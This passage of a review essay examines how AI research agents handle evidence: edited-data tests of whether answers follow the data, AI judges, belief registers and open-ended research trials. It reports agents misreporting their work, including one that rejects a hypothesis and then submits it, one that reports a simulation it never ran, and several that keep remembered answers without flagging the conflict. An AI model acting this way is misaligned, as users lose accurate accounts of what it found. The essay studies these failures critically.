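Files can also contain clues that they have been edited. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name left in the header of a compressed file, and some files included summaries calculated from the original data. Zhang and Li therefore ran every version, including the original, through the same cleaning program, so that the edited files would differ from the original in evidence but not in format.

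Finally, they ran the same agent on each version with the same prompt, in a fresh workspace without web access. Each time, the agent gave an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100, and a label for whether the data supported it: "supports", "partially supports", "does not support" or "cannot determine".

### Evidence-grounded accuracy

Zhang and Li combine the results in a measure called evidence-grounded accuracy, or EGA:

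$$\text{EGA} = \Pr\Big[\,a(E)=c^\star \;\wedge\; \big(a(T_BE)\neq a(E)\,\vee\,\text{flag}(T_BE)\big)\;\wedge\; a(T_CE)=c'\,\Big]$$

Here *E* is the original data, *T<sub>B</sub>E* is the version with the evidence withdrawn, and *T<sub>C</sub>E* is the version with the evidence reversed. The agent's answer on each is *a*, the benchmark's key is *c*<sup>⋆</sup>, and *c′* is the answer that the reversed data support. "Flag" means the agent states that the data don't support an answer. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or".

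The formula counts a correct answer only if the agent also changes or flags it when the evidence is removed, and switches to the new answer when the evidence is reversed. The preserved version is not part of the formula, but is used to check that agents do not change their answers merely because someone has edited the file.

In an invented example, an agent answers 19 of 20 questions correctly on the original data. On the edited versions, those 19 questions turn out as follows:

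| Evidence withdrawn | Evidence reversed | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Changes or flags the answer | Gives the new answer | 8 |
| Keeps the answer without a flag | Gives the new answer | 4 |
| Keeps the answer without a flag | Keeps the old answer | 4 |
| Changes or flags the answer | Keeps the old answer | 2 |
| Keeps the answer without a flag | Gives some other answer | 1 |

The agent's accuracy is 19/20, or 95 per cent, but its evidence-grounded accuracy is 8/20, or 40 per cent. Of the 19 questions it answered correctly, it responded to the withdrawal of evidence on 10, to the reversal of evidence on 12, and to both on 8. An agent that keeps its answer when the evidence is withdrawn but changes it to match reversed evidence may be ruling out the other options. One that keeps its answer both times may be relying on memory. These are interpretations of behaviour, since the test doesn't examine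 what happens inside the model.

### Why one run cannot certify grounding

Zhang and Li prove that reading an agent's code and explanation can't certify that its answer is grounded in the evidence. They imagine two agents that, given the original tendon file, run the same code, see the same output, write the same explanation and answer PECAM1. Given the reversed file, one would answer PAX7 and the other would still answer PECAM1.

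Any score based only on the original run is a function *M*(*τ*, *a*, *c*<sup>⋆</sup>) of the complete record of the run, the answer and the key. All three are the same for both agents, so *M* must give them the same score, even though only one of them follows the evidence. Therefore no such score can certify that an agent follows the evidence, however closely a reader or an AI judge studies the record.

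The record can still rule out grounding, since an agent that never opened the file can't have based its answer on it. Zhang and Li state their result for every possible run, which is therefore slightly too strong. A thorough analysis may also make grounding more likely without proving it. The argument applies to their own test too, because an agent that follows one reversal might ignore another. But editing the data gives experimental evidence about the kinds of edits tried, which the record of an unedited run can't provide.

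### What the agents did

The study used 18 questions from BAISBench, a benchmark built from published single-cell studies. A single statistic could settle only 22 of the 193 questions in the relevant part of the benchmark, and for four of those the original data did not support the answer key. Zhang and Li added four problems with synthetic data from another benchmark, GeneBench-Pro. They tested five models in three scaffolds: three Claude models in Claude Code, two GPT models in Codex CLI, and one of the Claude models again in Biomni, which is built for biomedical research. They ran each task three times in Claude Code and Codex CLI, and once in Biomni.

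On the single-cell questions, the results were:

| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Followed reversed evidence | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni (Claude Sonnet 5) | 100% | not tested | 67% | 39% |

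The data raised the average accuracy of the three agents in Claude Code by only 12 points, from 83 to 95 per cent. Their average EGA was 41 per cent. Edits that preserved the evidence changed their answers no more often than rerunning the agents did.

Without the evidence, these agents still earned 77 per cent of the available credit. In 35 per cent of runs they stated that the data could not settle the question, but in 84 per cent of those runs they still chose the answer in the key. When the evidence was reversed, they followed it in 61 per cent of runs and kept the old answer in 30 per cent.

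Haiku, the least accurate agent, had the highest EGA, but this is weak evidence that less capable models follow data better. Part of Haiku's lead came from cases where it changed its answer after evidence was withdrawn but did not say that evidence was missing. On a stricter version of the measure, which requires the agent to say this, every agent scored between 17 and 28 per cent. The estimates are also imprecise because they rest on only 18 questions. The 95 per cent interval for how often Opus follows a reversal, for example, runs from 39 to 80 per cent. Few of the benchmark's questions suited the method, so 41 per cent is not an estimate for AI-run biology in general.

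An agent might keep its old answer because it can't analyse the data well enough to notice the change. To check this, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in ten tasks with a code such as G21386, in both the files and the questions. This left the evidence unchanged but stopped the models from using what they had learned about particular genes. For the Claude agents in Claude Code, accuracy without data fell from 87 to 27 per cent, close to chance, while accuracy with data fell only from 94 to 91 per cent. With the names replaced, the agents followed reversed evidence in 93 per cent of runs, up from 58 per cent. So they could do the analysis, and what they had learned about the genes had evidently interfered with their use of the data.

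One comparison fits this explanation less well. With the names visible, the Claude agents followed 62 per cent of reversals in runs where the model had also answered correctly without data, and 57 per cent in the others. If memory were the only obstacle, the first figure should be lower than the second. But the two groups of runs involved different questions, so the experiment with hidden names is the better test because it used the same questions with and without the names.

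### Scores that favour the old answer

Zhang and Li also tested the scoring. They calculated how often a run that followed a reversal scored higher than one that did not, counting ties as half. A good scoring method should come close to 1. The benchmark's own scoring method got 0.11, which is unsurprising because it used the original key and had no information about the edit.

The AI judges had more information, since they read a condensed record of each run, including any remark that evidence was missing. But they also received the answer key, and they did no better, with figures of 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.10 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 noted that a gene called TMPRSS2 was absent and described its answer as a "low-confidence extrapolation". The Opus judge gave it 6 out of 10. When the instructions added that matching the key was not enough, the same judge gave it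 2, and the overall figures rose to 0.83 for Opus and 0.73 for Sol.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found that a judge's learned knowledge can also distort its marking when the passage an answer should follow contradicts that knowledge.

Adding the option "The provided data are insufficient" helped when evidence was missing. The Claude agents never chose it on the original data, but they chose it in 57 per cent of runs with the evidence withdrawn, and the credit they earned there fell from 77 to 31 per cent. The option made little difference when the evidence was reversed, where the data still supported an answer.

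The synthetic problems had the opposite fault. In one, agents estimated how much the strength of a loop in folded DNA differed between patients and healthy controls. Zhang and Li then swapped the two groups, and Opus correctly reversed the sign of its estimate, from 1.87 to −1.87. Both estimates were too far from the true values, 2.40 and −2.40, to pass. Opus therefore got zero each time, and the grader could not distinguish it from an agent that had ignored the swap.

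### When keeping the old answer is reasonable

Following the evidence in a file is not always the same as reaching the most probable conclusion. A chemist who measures the boiling point of water at sea level as 58 °C should suspect her thermometer before her textbook. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, weighs a familiar hypothesis against a new one with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. In terms of odds, with *D* for the data, the rule is

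$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(D\mid\text{new hypothesis})}{P(D\mid\text{familiar hypothesis})}$$

Both odds are for the new hypothesis against the familiar one, and the fraction measures how much better the new hypothesis explains the data.

Suppose an agent starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that PECAM1 rather than PAX7 marks endothelial cells. If PAX7 were the marker, the reversed file would look exactly as it does. If PECAM1 were the marker, the file could look like that only if someone had mixed up the labels, which we can suppose happens in one file in 100. The file is therefore 100 times as likely if PAX7 is the marker, which cuts the odds in favour of PECAM1 to 10 to 1. A second file with the same pattern from an unrelated laboratory shifts the odds by another factor of 100, to 10 to 1 in favour of PAX7. A copy of the first file adds nothing, because it would repeat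 any mix-up.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a game in which the right moment to switch is known exactly. A key normally opens a chest 80 per cent of the time, but on 5 per cent of chests the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After *k* failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

$$\pi(k)=\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times 0.2^{k}}$$

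This gives 21 per cent after one failure, 57 per cent after two and 87 per cent after three. The hammer is the better choice above about 44 per cent, so the key is worth trying again after one failure but not after two.

Small language models trained on games by an ideal player learned these proportions closely, choosing the hammer 22 per cent of the time after one failure and 56 per cent after two. Reinforcement learning then moved both figures towards the better choice, to 10 and 77 per cent. But when the switch after two failures made up at most one in 232 decisions in the training games, none of 90 models learned it, and they chose the hammer even less than before. With four to eight times as much reinforcement learning, 15 of 20 models learned it at the one-in-232 level. These were tiny models in a toy world, but rewarding correct answers probably gives an agent little practice at changing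 its answer in response to evidence if it can answer most training questions correctly from memory.

What the question asks also matters. The tendon question is about a marker that researchers used, and swapping two columns in a file doesn't change what they used. In another task, the data supplied to Claude Sonnet 5 showed RHO, a gene it expected in the eye's rod cells, as most active in cone cells. It concluded that the column "looks mis-annotated" and answered rods. The agent's suspicion was correct, because Zhang and Li had moved the values, but EGA counts the answer as a failure.

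Zhang and Li reply that the agents treated data as suspect only when it contradicted the expected answer, and that most runs that kept the old answer did not mention a conflict. Agents also followed only 67 per cent of reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types. Such proportions vary between samples, so general knowledge is a poor reason to reject the figures in a file. However, only 13 per cent of the runs that kept the old answer described the data as fully supporting it.

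Elimination is also a valid way to reason when exactly one of four options is right. The other three genes in the tendon question are well-known markers of other cells, so an agent could choose PECAM1 without any measurement of it. When the names were hidden, agents checked the three remaining genes in the data, found that none fitted, and chose the missing one. That answer did use the data, because deleting the correct gene removes the evidence for it but leaves the evidence against the others. Roughly a fifth of the correct runs followed this pattern, so counting them as grounded would raise the Claude agents' figure from 41 per cent to about 60 per cent.

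Elimination is weak because it assumes that the right answer is on the list, which an examiner guarantees but nobody does in research. An agent that uses elimination should therefore say so. Opus did say that PECAM1 was missing and was the only option left, but it labelled the data "partially supports", so this did not count as a flag in the test.

Keeping an old answer is therefore a fault when the question is about what this dataset shows, or when independent evidence is strong enough to outweigh the agent's earlier belief. It is also a fault to keep the answer without reporting the conflict, even if the answer is right, because the user then can't investigate whether the file or the textbook is wrong.

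### Conflicts in documents, tables and altered laws

Earlier studies disagreed about how often language models follow a passage that contradicts what they learned in training. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues found that models kept the learned answer about 47 per cent of the time. In 2024 Xie and colleagues found that models followed the passage about 96 per cent of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the difference to the passages. The older study replaced a name but left details that still fitted the original, while the later one used fluent text written for the purpose.

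In Jeripity Venkata's own tests, models were given a single false sentence that contradicted a fact, for example by naming the wrong director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 per cent. When the models had already given their own answer, the figures fell to 85.1 and 84.0 per cent, and facts about popular subjects were harder to overturn. Accepting nearly every false sentence is the opposite fault to ignoring a deleted gene.

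The same model can fail to follow a passage it was told to use and be swayed by one it was told to ignore. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to answer only from a passage, its accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower if the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted what the model had learned. When they told it to answer only from its own knowledge, a plausible passage that contradicted that knowledge reduced its accuracy from 89.2 to 33.7 per cent.

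These models accepted a plain sentence more readily than Zhang and Li's agents accepted reversed data, perhaps because the agents had to work the answer out. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, changed facts in a football database, such as players' birthplaces and clubs' stadiums, and compared models' accuracy on the original and altered tables. GPT-5.4-Mini's accuracy didn't fall when it only had to look up a value. It fell 10 points when the model had to combine tables and 19 when it also had to work out which records mattered, for example by ordering transfers by date. Some of this drop may come from failed calculations rather than from overruling the table, since the model can make up for a failed calculation by remembering the answer only when the table is unaltered.

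The same pattern appears in other material. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that when models misread edited pictures, they often give the answer that would have been right for a normal picture. An agent in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) responded correctly to 92 per cent of edits that kept a text's meaning but only 69 per cent of edits that changed it. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) found that models' confidence rose appropriately when they were given true evidence but did not consistently follow the rules of probability for other kinds of evidence.

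Models seem to fail most severely on altered laws of nature, but this evidence is harder to interpret. In *SciGame*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) gave nine models four observations and asked for the formula behind them. GPT-6 Astra found the exact formula in 66.7 per cent of runs for well-known historical laws, but no model ever found it for altered versions of the same laws. (The paper gives the nine models' average on the real laws as 58.6 per cent, though the figures in its results table average about 52.) Four observations may be too few to identify an unfamiliar formula. When Astra was given both formulas and only had to choose which one applied, it succeeded in 88.3 per cent of runs with the altered laws and 81.7 per cent with the real ones. It could evidently follow the data against a familiar law when given the alternative. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, succeeded on the same task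 in 90 per cent of runs with the real laws but only 40 per cent with the altered ones, so a preference for familiar laws may still explain part of its failure to find the altered formulas.

Chauhan describes a clearer case of an agent setting aside its own result. In a simulated world, drag increased as speed to the power 1.6. The agent's analysis favoured a power of about 1.54, but it reported the familiar law in which drag is proportional to speed, because that law is simpler. The simpler law still predicted new data well enough to pass the test. Chauhan had graded only 22 of 60 planned trials, with two trials of unaltered laws for comparison, and does not claim that familiarity caused the failures.

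How a model resolves such conflicts also depends on the wording of the question. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 openly available models false statements, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then asked about them. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, but rephrasing the question alone could shift a model's reliance on memory by 80 percentage points or more. They conclude that the balance between memory and context is not a stable property of a model.

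A researcher who wants to know whether an agent uses her data therefore has to test it with her own files and questions. She can copy a spreadsheet, swap the values of two columns that affect the answer, and ask the same question in a fresh session. The question should ask what this spreadsheet shows, so that the correct answer depends on the data and not on general knowledge. She should also try several wordings. If the answer stays the same, she can hide the column names and ask again. If the answer changes this time, the agent can read the data, but she shouldn't rely on it to report a result that contradicts what it learned in training.

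## Judging whether automated research follows scientific method

An agent that reads every file correctly can still investigate badly, for example by trying only one explanation or dropping a good one after a weak test. The edited-data tests described above check whether a single answer depends on the evidence, but scientific method is largely about how the many steps of an investigation connect.

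### An investigation as a graph

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied those connections by turning the records of agents' runs into graphs. A record, or trace, contains the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Each step gets a label. A hypothesis is a claim that the agent could still revise, a test is an action taken to get information, and evidence is the information returned. A judgement interprets the evidence, an update replaces one hypothesis with another, and a commitment settles on an answer. Lines between the steps show which steps tested, informed or contradicted others.

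In this invented trace of a disciplined investigation, an agent has to find out whether a solution contains silver or lead. Adding chloride has already produced a white solid.

| Step | What happens | Label | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent proposes silver | Hypothesis | Based on the white solid |
| 2 | It heats the solid in water, which dissolves lead chloride but not silver chloride | Test | Tests step 1 |
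| 3 | The solid dissolves | Evidence | Result of step 2 |
| 4 | "Silver chloride would have stayed solid" | Judgement | Contradicts step 1 |
| 5 | The agent proposes lead instead | Update | Replaces step 1 |
| 6 | It adds chromate to a fresh sample, which turns lead yellow and silver brick-red | Test | Tests step 5 |
| 7 | A yellow solid forms | Evidence | Result of step 6 |
| 8 | The agent reports lead | Commitment | Rests on steps 3 and 7 |

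The faulty trace is real and comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent had to identify a molecule from its spectra and proposed that it was an isopropyl ester (hypothesis). It simulated the compound's hydrogen spectrum (test). The simulation gave a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had one from only three (evidence). The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester" (judgement), then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer (commitment). In the graph, a line marked "contradicts" runs from the judgement to the hypothesis, but no line leads from the hypothesis to a replacement.

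The agent's excuse was that simulations are approximate. That could explain a small shift in a signal's position, but not the missing hydrogens, because an isopropyl group has six of them in those places however accurate the simulation is.

### What the traces contained

Ríos-García and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains. In four of these, the agent mainly has to carry out a known procedure: simulating molecules, building model surfaces for catalysis, training a machine-learning model, or operating an atomic force microscope. In three others, it has to discover the structure of a molecule, the ions in a solution, or the wiring of a resistor network. Planning a chemical synthesis lies in between. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, each in two simple scaffolds. In one, called ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as a single text.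 The other passes tool calls through a structured interface.

The best combinations had near-perfect scores on guided simulation and surface-building tasks, but no combination reached 60 per cent on the broadest versions of the ion and molecule tasks.

The figures on reasoning come from a much smaller sample, of 626 ReAct traces according to the appendix. Each figure is the share of traces in which a pattern occurs at least once:

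| Pattern | All | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence never used | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| A hypothesis never tested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No belief updated in the whole trace | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Refutation led to a revised hypothesis | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Independent tests converged on one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

(The appendix also gives 88 per cent for unused evidence in both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, which conflicts with its own table.)

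Some of the lapses were glaring. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 obtained a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, then guessed structures one by one without consulting the list. In another, GPT-4o treated a folder as a file. It attributed a later error to the heating rate of its simulation and never went back to the original mistake.

The 68 per cent is the share of runs in which at least one piece of evidence went unused, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. Suppose an agent receives 15 results in a run and each has a 7 per cent chance of going unused. The chance that at least one goes unused is then 1 − 0.93<sup>15</sup>, or 66 per cent. Longer runs therefore look worse on this measure. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made the most tool calls, has the highest rate of unused evidence despite performing best.

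Not every instance is a fault, either. The labelling instructions classify all tool output as evidence, which would include a message that a file has been saved. An agent whose first hypothesis is right has no need to revise it. The 26 per cent is a share of all traces, including those in which nothing was refuted, so it does not measure how often agents revise a hypothesis after a refutation. A more serious problem is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 left a contradiction unresolved in 23 per cent of its traces, and GPT-4o did so in 24 per cent.

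Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models under study, also did the labelling. Three experts reviewed its work on 25 traces and agreed with it 95.7 per cent of the time, slightly more than they agreed with each other. However, they appear to have marked only existing labels and lines as correct or incorrect, which would not reveal lines the model had left out. The model had been told to omit a line when uncertain. A missing line makes a hypothesis count as untested or evidence as unused, so a cautious labeller would make the agents look less disciplined than they were.

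These problems affect the percentages more than the main finding. Even if the true rate of untested hypotheses is well below 53 per cent, independent tests converged in only 7 per cent of traces, which is low for tasks that reward cross-checking. The convergence rate also varied little by task, staying at or below 10 per cent in every group of domains.

### How much the scaffold can repair

Developers often try to improve an agent by changing its scaffold. To estimate how much this matters, Ríos-García and colleagues calculated each model's reasoning ability from its answers to 20 to 25 reasoning questions per domain. They then built a statistical model to predict success on the full tasks. Of the variation the statistical model explained, 41.4 per cent was associated with estimated reasoning ability, 30.1 per cent with the domain and breadth of the task, and 1.5 per cent with the scaffold.

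In their abstract, Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the 41.4 per cent to the base model as a whole, which is slightly more than their calculation supports. With only three models, the ability estimate could also reflect any other difference between them. The 1.5 per cent applies to a choice between two minimal scaffolds. The study left out more elaborate ones, such as those with several agents or a separate planner, so the figure can't show that better scaffolds wouldn't help.

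In a further experiment, the researchers replayed the steps of an earlier successful run in a new agent's conversation and let the agent continue from there. In machine-learning tasks, one or two successful steps were enough to raise the success rate. In the ion, molecule and synthesis tasks, the rate rose only when the agent received nearly the whole run, up to the last step or two. When agents received the late steps of a failed run instead, they continued its bad reasoning, and success in the ion and molecule tasks fell to 12 per cent or less.

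According to the abstract, the faulty reasoning patterns persist even with near-complete successful traces. But the results reported for this experiment are success rates, which did improve, so the claim about patterns has weaker support.

Repetition made the agents' unreliability more visible. If an agent solves a task with probability *p*, the chance that it succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts is

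$$\text{Pass}^{k}=p^{k}$$

An agent that succeeds half the time will succeed four times in a row in 6 per cent of cases (0.5<sup>4</sup>) and five times in a row in 3 per cent. An agent that succeeds 95 per cent of the time will succeed five times in a row in 77 per cent of cases. In the ion and molecule tasks, Pass<sup>*k*</sup> fell below 5 per cent by the fourth to sixth attempt.

The decay shows that the agents reached different answers to the same problem, which an average score cannot show. An agent that always solved half of the tasks and never solved the others would also average 50 per cent, but its Pass<sup>*k*</sup> would stay at 50 per cent for any *k*. Task selection caused some of the decay, because the researchers drew the replayed runs from tasks that agents solved in 20 to 80 per cent of attempts.

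### Applying Bayes' rule when the problem supplies the numbers

Evidence from newer models seems to point the other way. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether language models can update probabilities correctly. They invented worlds with eight classes of fictional protein and six possible experiments, so that the answers could not be in any model's training data. The model received the starting probability of each class, the exact probability of every experimental result in each class, and the results so far, and had to state the new probabilities. Bayes' rule, given above as odds between two hypotheses, also works for several. The new probability of each class is its old probability times the chance of the result in that class, divided by the sum of these products over all classes.

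Suppose three classes have starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a result has a chance of 0.1 in the first class and 0.4 in each of the others. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of the result in that class gives 0.05, 0.12 and 0.08. Dividing each of these by their sum, 0.25, gives new probabilities of 0.20, 0.48 and 0.32.

Without a reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, all five models tested ended up giving the correct class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian agent did. With reasoning switched on, the three models that supported it came very close to the exact answer. Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal agent throughout, and the remaining errors were arithmetic errors.

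In a harder version, no formula gives the chances of a result, so they have to be estimated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation, but without a way to run code, it reported the output of a simulation it had not run. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the ideal agent.

Both sets of results can be true, because updating a probability is only one step of an investigation. In the protein worlds, the list of classes is complete, the problem states how each result bears on each class, and the prompt asks for new probabilities every time. The agent with the isopropyl ester had to think of the candidate molecules itself, choose a test, and recognise that three missing hydrogens ruled its candidate out. It recognised this but did not act on it, and nobody had asked it to state how probable the ester still was.

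The two studies also have no model in common. Ríos-García and colleagues used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o and a September 2025 version of Claude. Newer reasoning models may well leave better traces, but there is some sign that they do not record their beliefs unless asked. In Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, 83 per cent of the classified steps of a planning agent running on GPT-5.5 were tests, and none were explicit belief updates. The agent may have updated its beliefs without recording it, but then a reader of the trace could not tell which result led to the change.

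Another reason to keep a written record is that long research projects usually span many conversations, and models' probability estimates can be less consistent across conversations than within one. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring at least 95 per cent with critics, and checked whether the answers together broke the rules of probability. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers broke them in 10 per cent of 30 scenarios. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, nearly every model broke nearly every rule more than half the time.

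### Whether a careless process can justify a correct result

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude from the agents' traces that the process behind the results cannot justify them as scientific knowledge until developers train reasoning itself. On the traditional account they cite, knowledge is more than true belief, because a lucky guess can be true. An agent that ignores contrary evidence could easily have reached a wrong answer, so a correct one is partly luck, and nobody knows how the agent will do on the next problem.

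One reply is that a process can justify its results by being reliable, however it works inside. A thermometer forms no hypotheses and revises no beliefs, but its reading justifies a claim about the water's temperature because people have checked that such thermometers are accurate. Rathkopf's defence of AlphaFold, discussed above, has this form. The traces offer some support for this reply. The agents were most successful in workflow tasks, although unused evidence was most common there, at 82 per cent of traces. It was least common, at 60 per cent, in the tasks with something hidden to discover. Someone who wants a routine simulation would learn more from an agent's record of success than from how closely its trace follows scientific method.

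The reply works only where agents are reliable. In the ion and molecule tasks, an agent that gives different answers on different days fails the tests of both reliability and method. As with AlphaFold's confidence scores, a good record on familiar problems is weaker evidence of how an agent will do on unfamiliar ones.

Another reply is that somebody else can check the result. Science has never required scientists to reach a hypothesis in a respectable way. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) opens with Richard Feynman's description of the search for a new law, which starts with a guess and then tests it against experiment. Similarly, a mathematical proof is valid even if the agent found it by chance. Bisht and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the trace study, accept that autonomous discovery is more feasible in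 mathematics, where a proof assistant (a program that checks each step of a proof) can give a result within seconds.

Checks in the natural sciences are slower and can give wrong results. Bisht and colleagues point out that an attempt to synthesise a new material can take months and its outcome still needs interpretation. How likely a passing claim is to be true also depends on what share of the tested claims are true. For example, a laboratory check might pass 80 per cent of true claims and 5 per cent of false ones. If agents produce 1,000 claims, of which 50 are true, the check passes 40 true claims and about 48 false ones, so fewer than half of the claims that pass are true. If 500 were true, 94 per cent of the claims that pass would be true.

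A second independent check of the same quality would raise the share in the first case from 46 to 93 per cent. Outside checking can therefore justify a result from a careless process, but such a result needs more checking than one from a careful process. The process hardly matters when a check is easy and decisive, as it is for a proof. But when a second experiment would cost too much, a reader has to rely on the process, and the traces give good reason to distrust it.

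### Keeping a record of beliefs

Takahara and Mizoguchi tried to improve the process with a scaffold called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent must enter each hypothesis in a register, with a probability and a reason for it. It can change the probability only by attaching evidence that it certifies as sound, and nobody can overwrite an entry. The agent may declare a hypothesis supported once its probability reaches 0.8 and refuted once it falls to 0.2. To shelve a hypothesis in between, it must give a reason.

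Agents with the register investigated which crystal structures a fixed computer model of atomic forces predicts for various compounds, and why. In one investigation, the agent gave a textbook mechanism a probability of 0.50, tested it, and lowered the probability to 0.14. It then proposed a refined version with a probability of 0.58, which it later lowered to 0.18. A reader can see which results caused each drop. With the register, 78 per cent of transitions from an evidence step led to a belief update, compared with none for the planning agent.

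That comparison shows less than it seems to. The scaffold makes the agent state a probability whenever it attaches evidence, so it is almost guaranteed to record more updates. Each agent was run three times, and the comparison measures the order of their steps, not how accurate their conclusions were. The probabilities are also the agent's own estimates, and nothing requires them to follow Bayes' rule.

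A more serious weakness is that the agent judges its own evidence. No hypothesis with an initial probability above 0.7 was overturned. As Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge, the agent may have given high probabilities only to good hypotheses, or it may not have tested the high-probability ones severely. Hypotheses formed by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for "supported". Weaker models also made poorer use of the register. GPT-5.4-mini left 36 per cent of its hypotheses unresolved, and in one run GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and attached no result to any of them.

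### Requiring attempts at refutation

A record shows what an agent tested, but it doesn't force the agent to run a test that its favoured hypothesis might fail. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) proposes making such tests compulsory. Under its falsification-first standard, nobody should accept an agent's analysis of existing data unless it comes with a serious attempt to refute its conclusion. Fa and Culjak argue that running one more check used to take a lot of work, but an agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can try to refute it just as easily.

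To show the danger, they gave two agents the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no connection. Both succeeded with defensible methods. The first reported that symptom scores fell by 0.045 points for every 10 nanomoles per litre of vitamin D, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.023 to 0.068. The second reported a change of practically zero.

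The two results conflict less than Fa and Culjak suggest. The second agent gave its figures per nanomole. Per ten nanomoles, its interval runs from a fall of 0.050 to a rise of 0.060. That range includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the effect the first had found. A reader who saw only "significant" in one report and "no evidence of an association" in the other would miss this. The demonstration still shows that an agent can deliver whichever conclusion its user asks for, but not how often an agent would mislead someone who asked a neutral question.

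Fa and Culjak cite a system called POPPER as evidence that automated refutation is feasible. It derives a series of predictions from a hypothesis, tests them on existing databases, and expresses each result as an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no real effect. Researchers can multiply the e-values of successive tests, and if there is no real effect, the product has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. Three tests with e-values of 4, 0.8 and 7 give 22.4, which passes that threshold even though the second test counted slightly against the hypothesis. In an expert comparison, POPPER did about as well as bioinformaticians with doctoral-level training and took much less time. However, it cannot run a new experiment, and Fa and Culjak hold that without one, an agent's conclusion in an empirical science should still count as a hypothesis.

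Automated research needs both a record of its tests and a requirement to attempt refutation. Without a record, an agent could run a hundred attempted refutations and report only the five that failed. An agent that isn't required to attempt refutation may keep an accurate record of easy tests. Bisht and colleagues recommend a persistent store of beliefs and a central public register where AI-generated hypotheses are entered before anyone tests them. Registering a hypothesis in advance prevents an agent from choosing it to fit the result. Somebody other than the agent should also judge whether each test was severe, and Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest an independent auditor.

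### Two open research questions

Agents in a more realistic trial had several of these safeguards. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resemble what a model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and extra computing power for experiments. It could keep a research log and send drafts to AI reviewers. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results from 1 to 6, as they would a conference submission.

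The grades were 2 and 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with human help only for matters such as a scaffold bug and a deadline extension. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers, but they dropped them after testing them on small, artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work, an inference its reviewer called "a huge leap".

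Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures: poor judgement of what counts as publishable research, uncreative responses to design flaws, failure to abandon dead ends, poor use of time and money, and gradual neglect of instructions. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget. In the agents' own review rounds, the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded to these objections by adding caveats.

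A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own scaffold, ended much the same way, although this agent found a more realistic dataset and used up its budget in just over two days. The evidence is still limited, since it covers only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own solutions in mind. Some members of the team were already publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The instructions also required a paper, so an agent could not simply report that it had failed.

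The researchers found no case in which an agent hid or misrepresented an experiment to make its paper more convincing, and both agents gave up attractive claims when their results went against them. But they abandoned hypotheses on evidence too weak to refute them, whereas agents in the trace study often kept hypotheses that the evidence contradicted.

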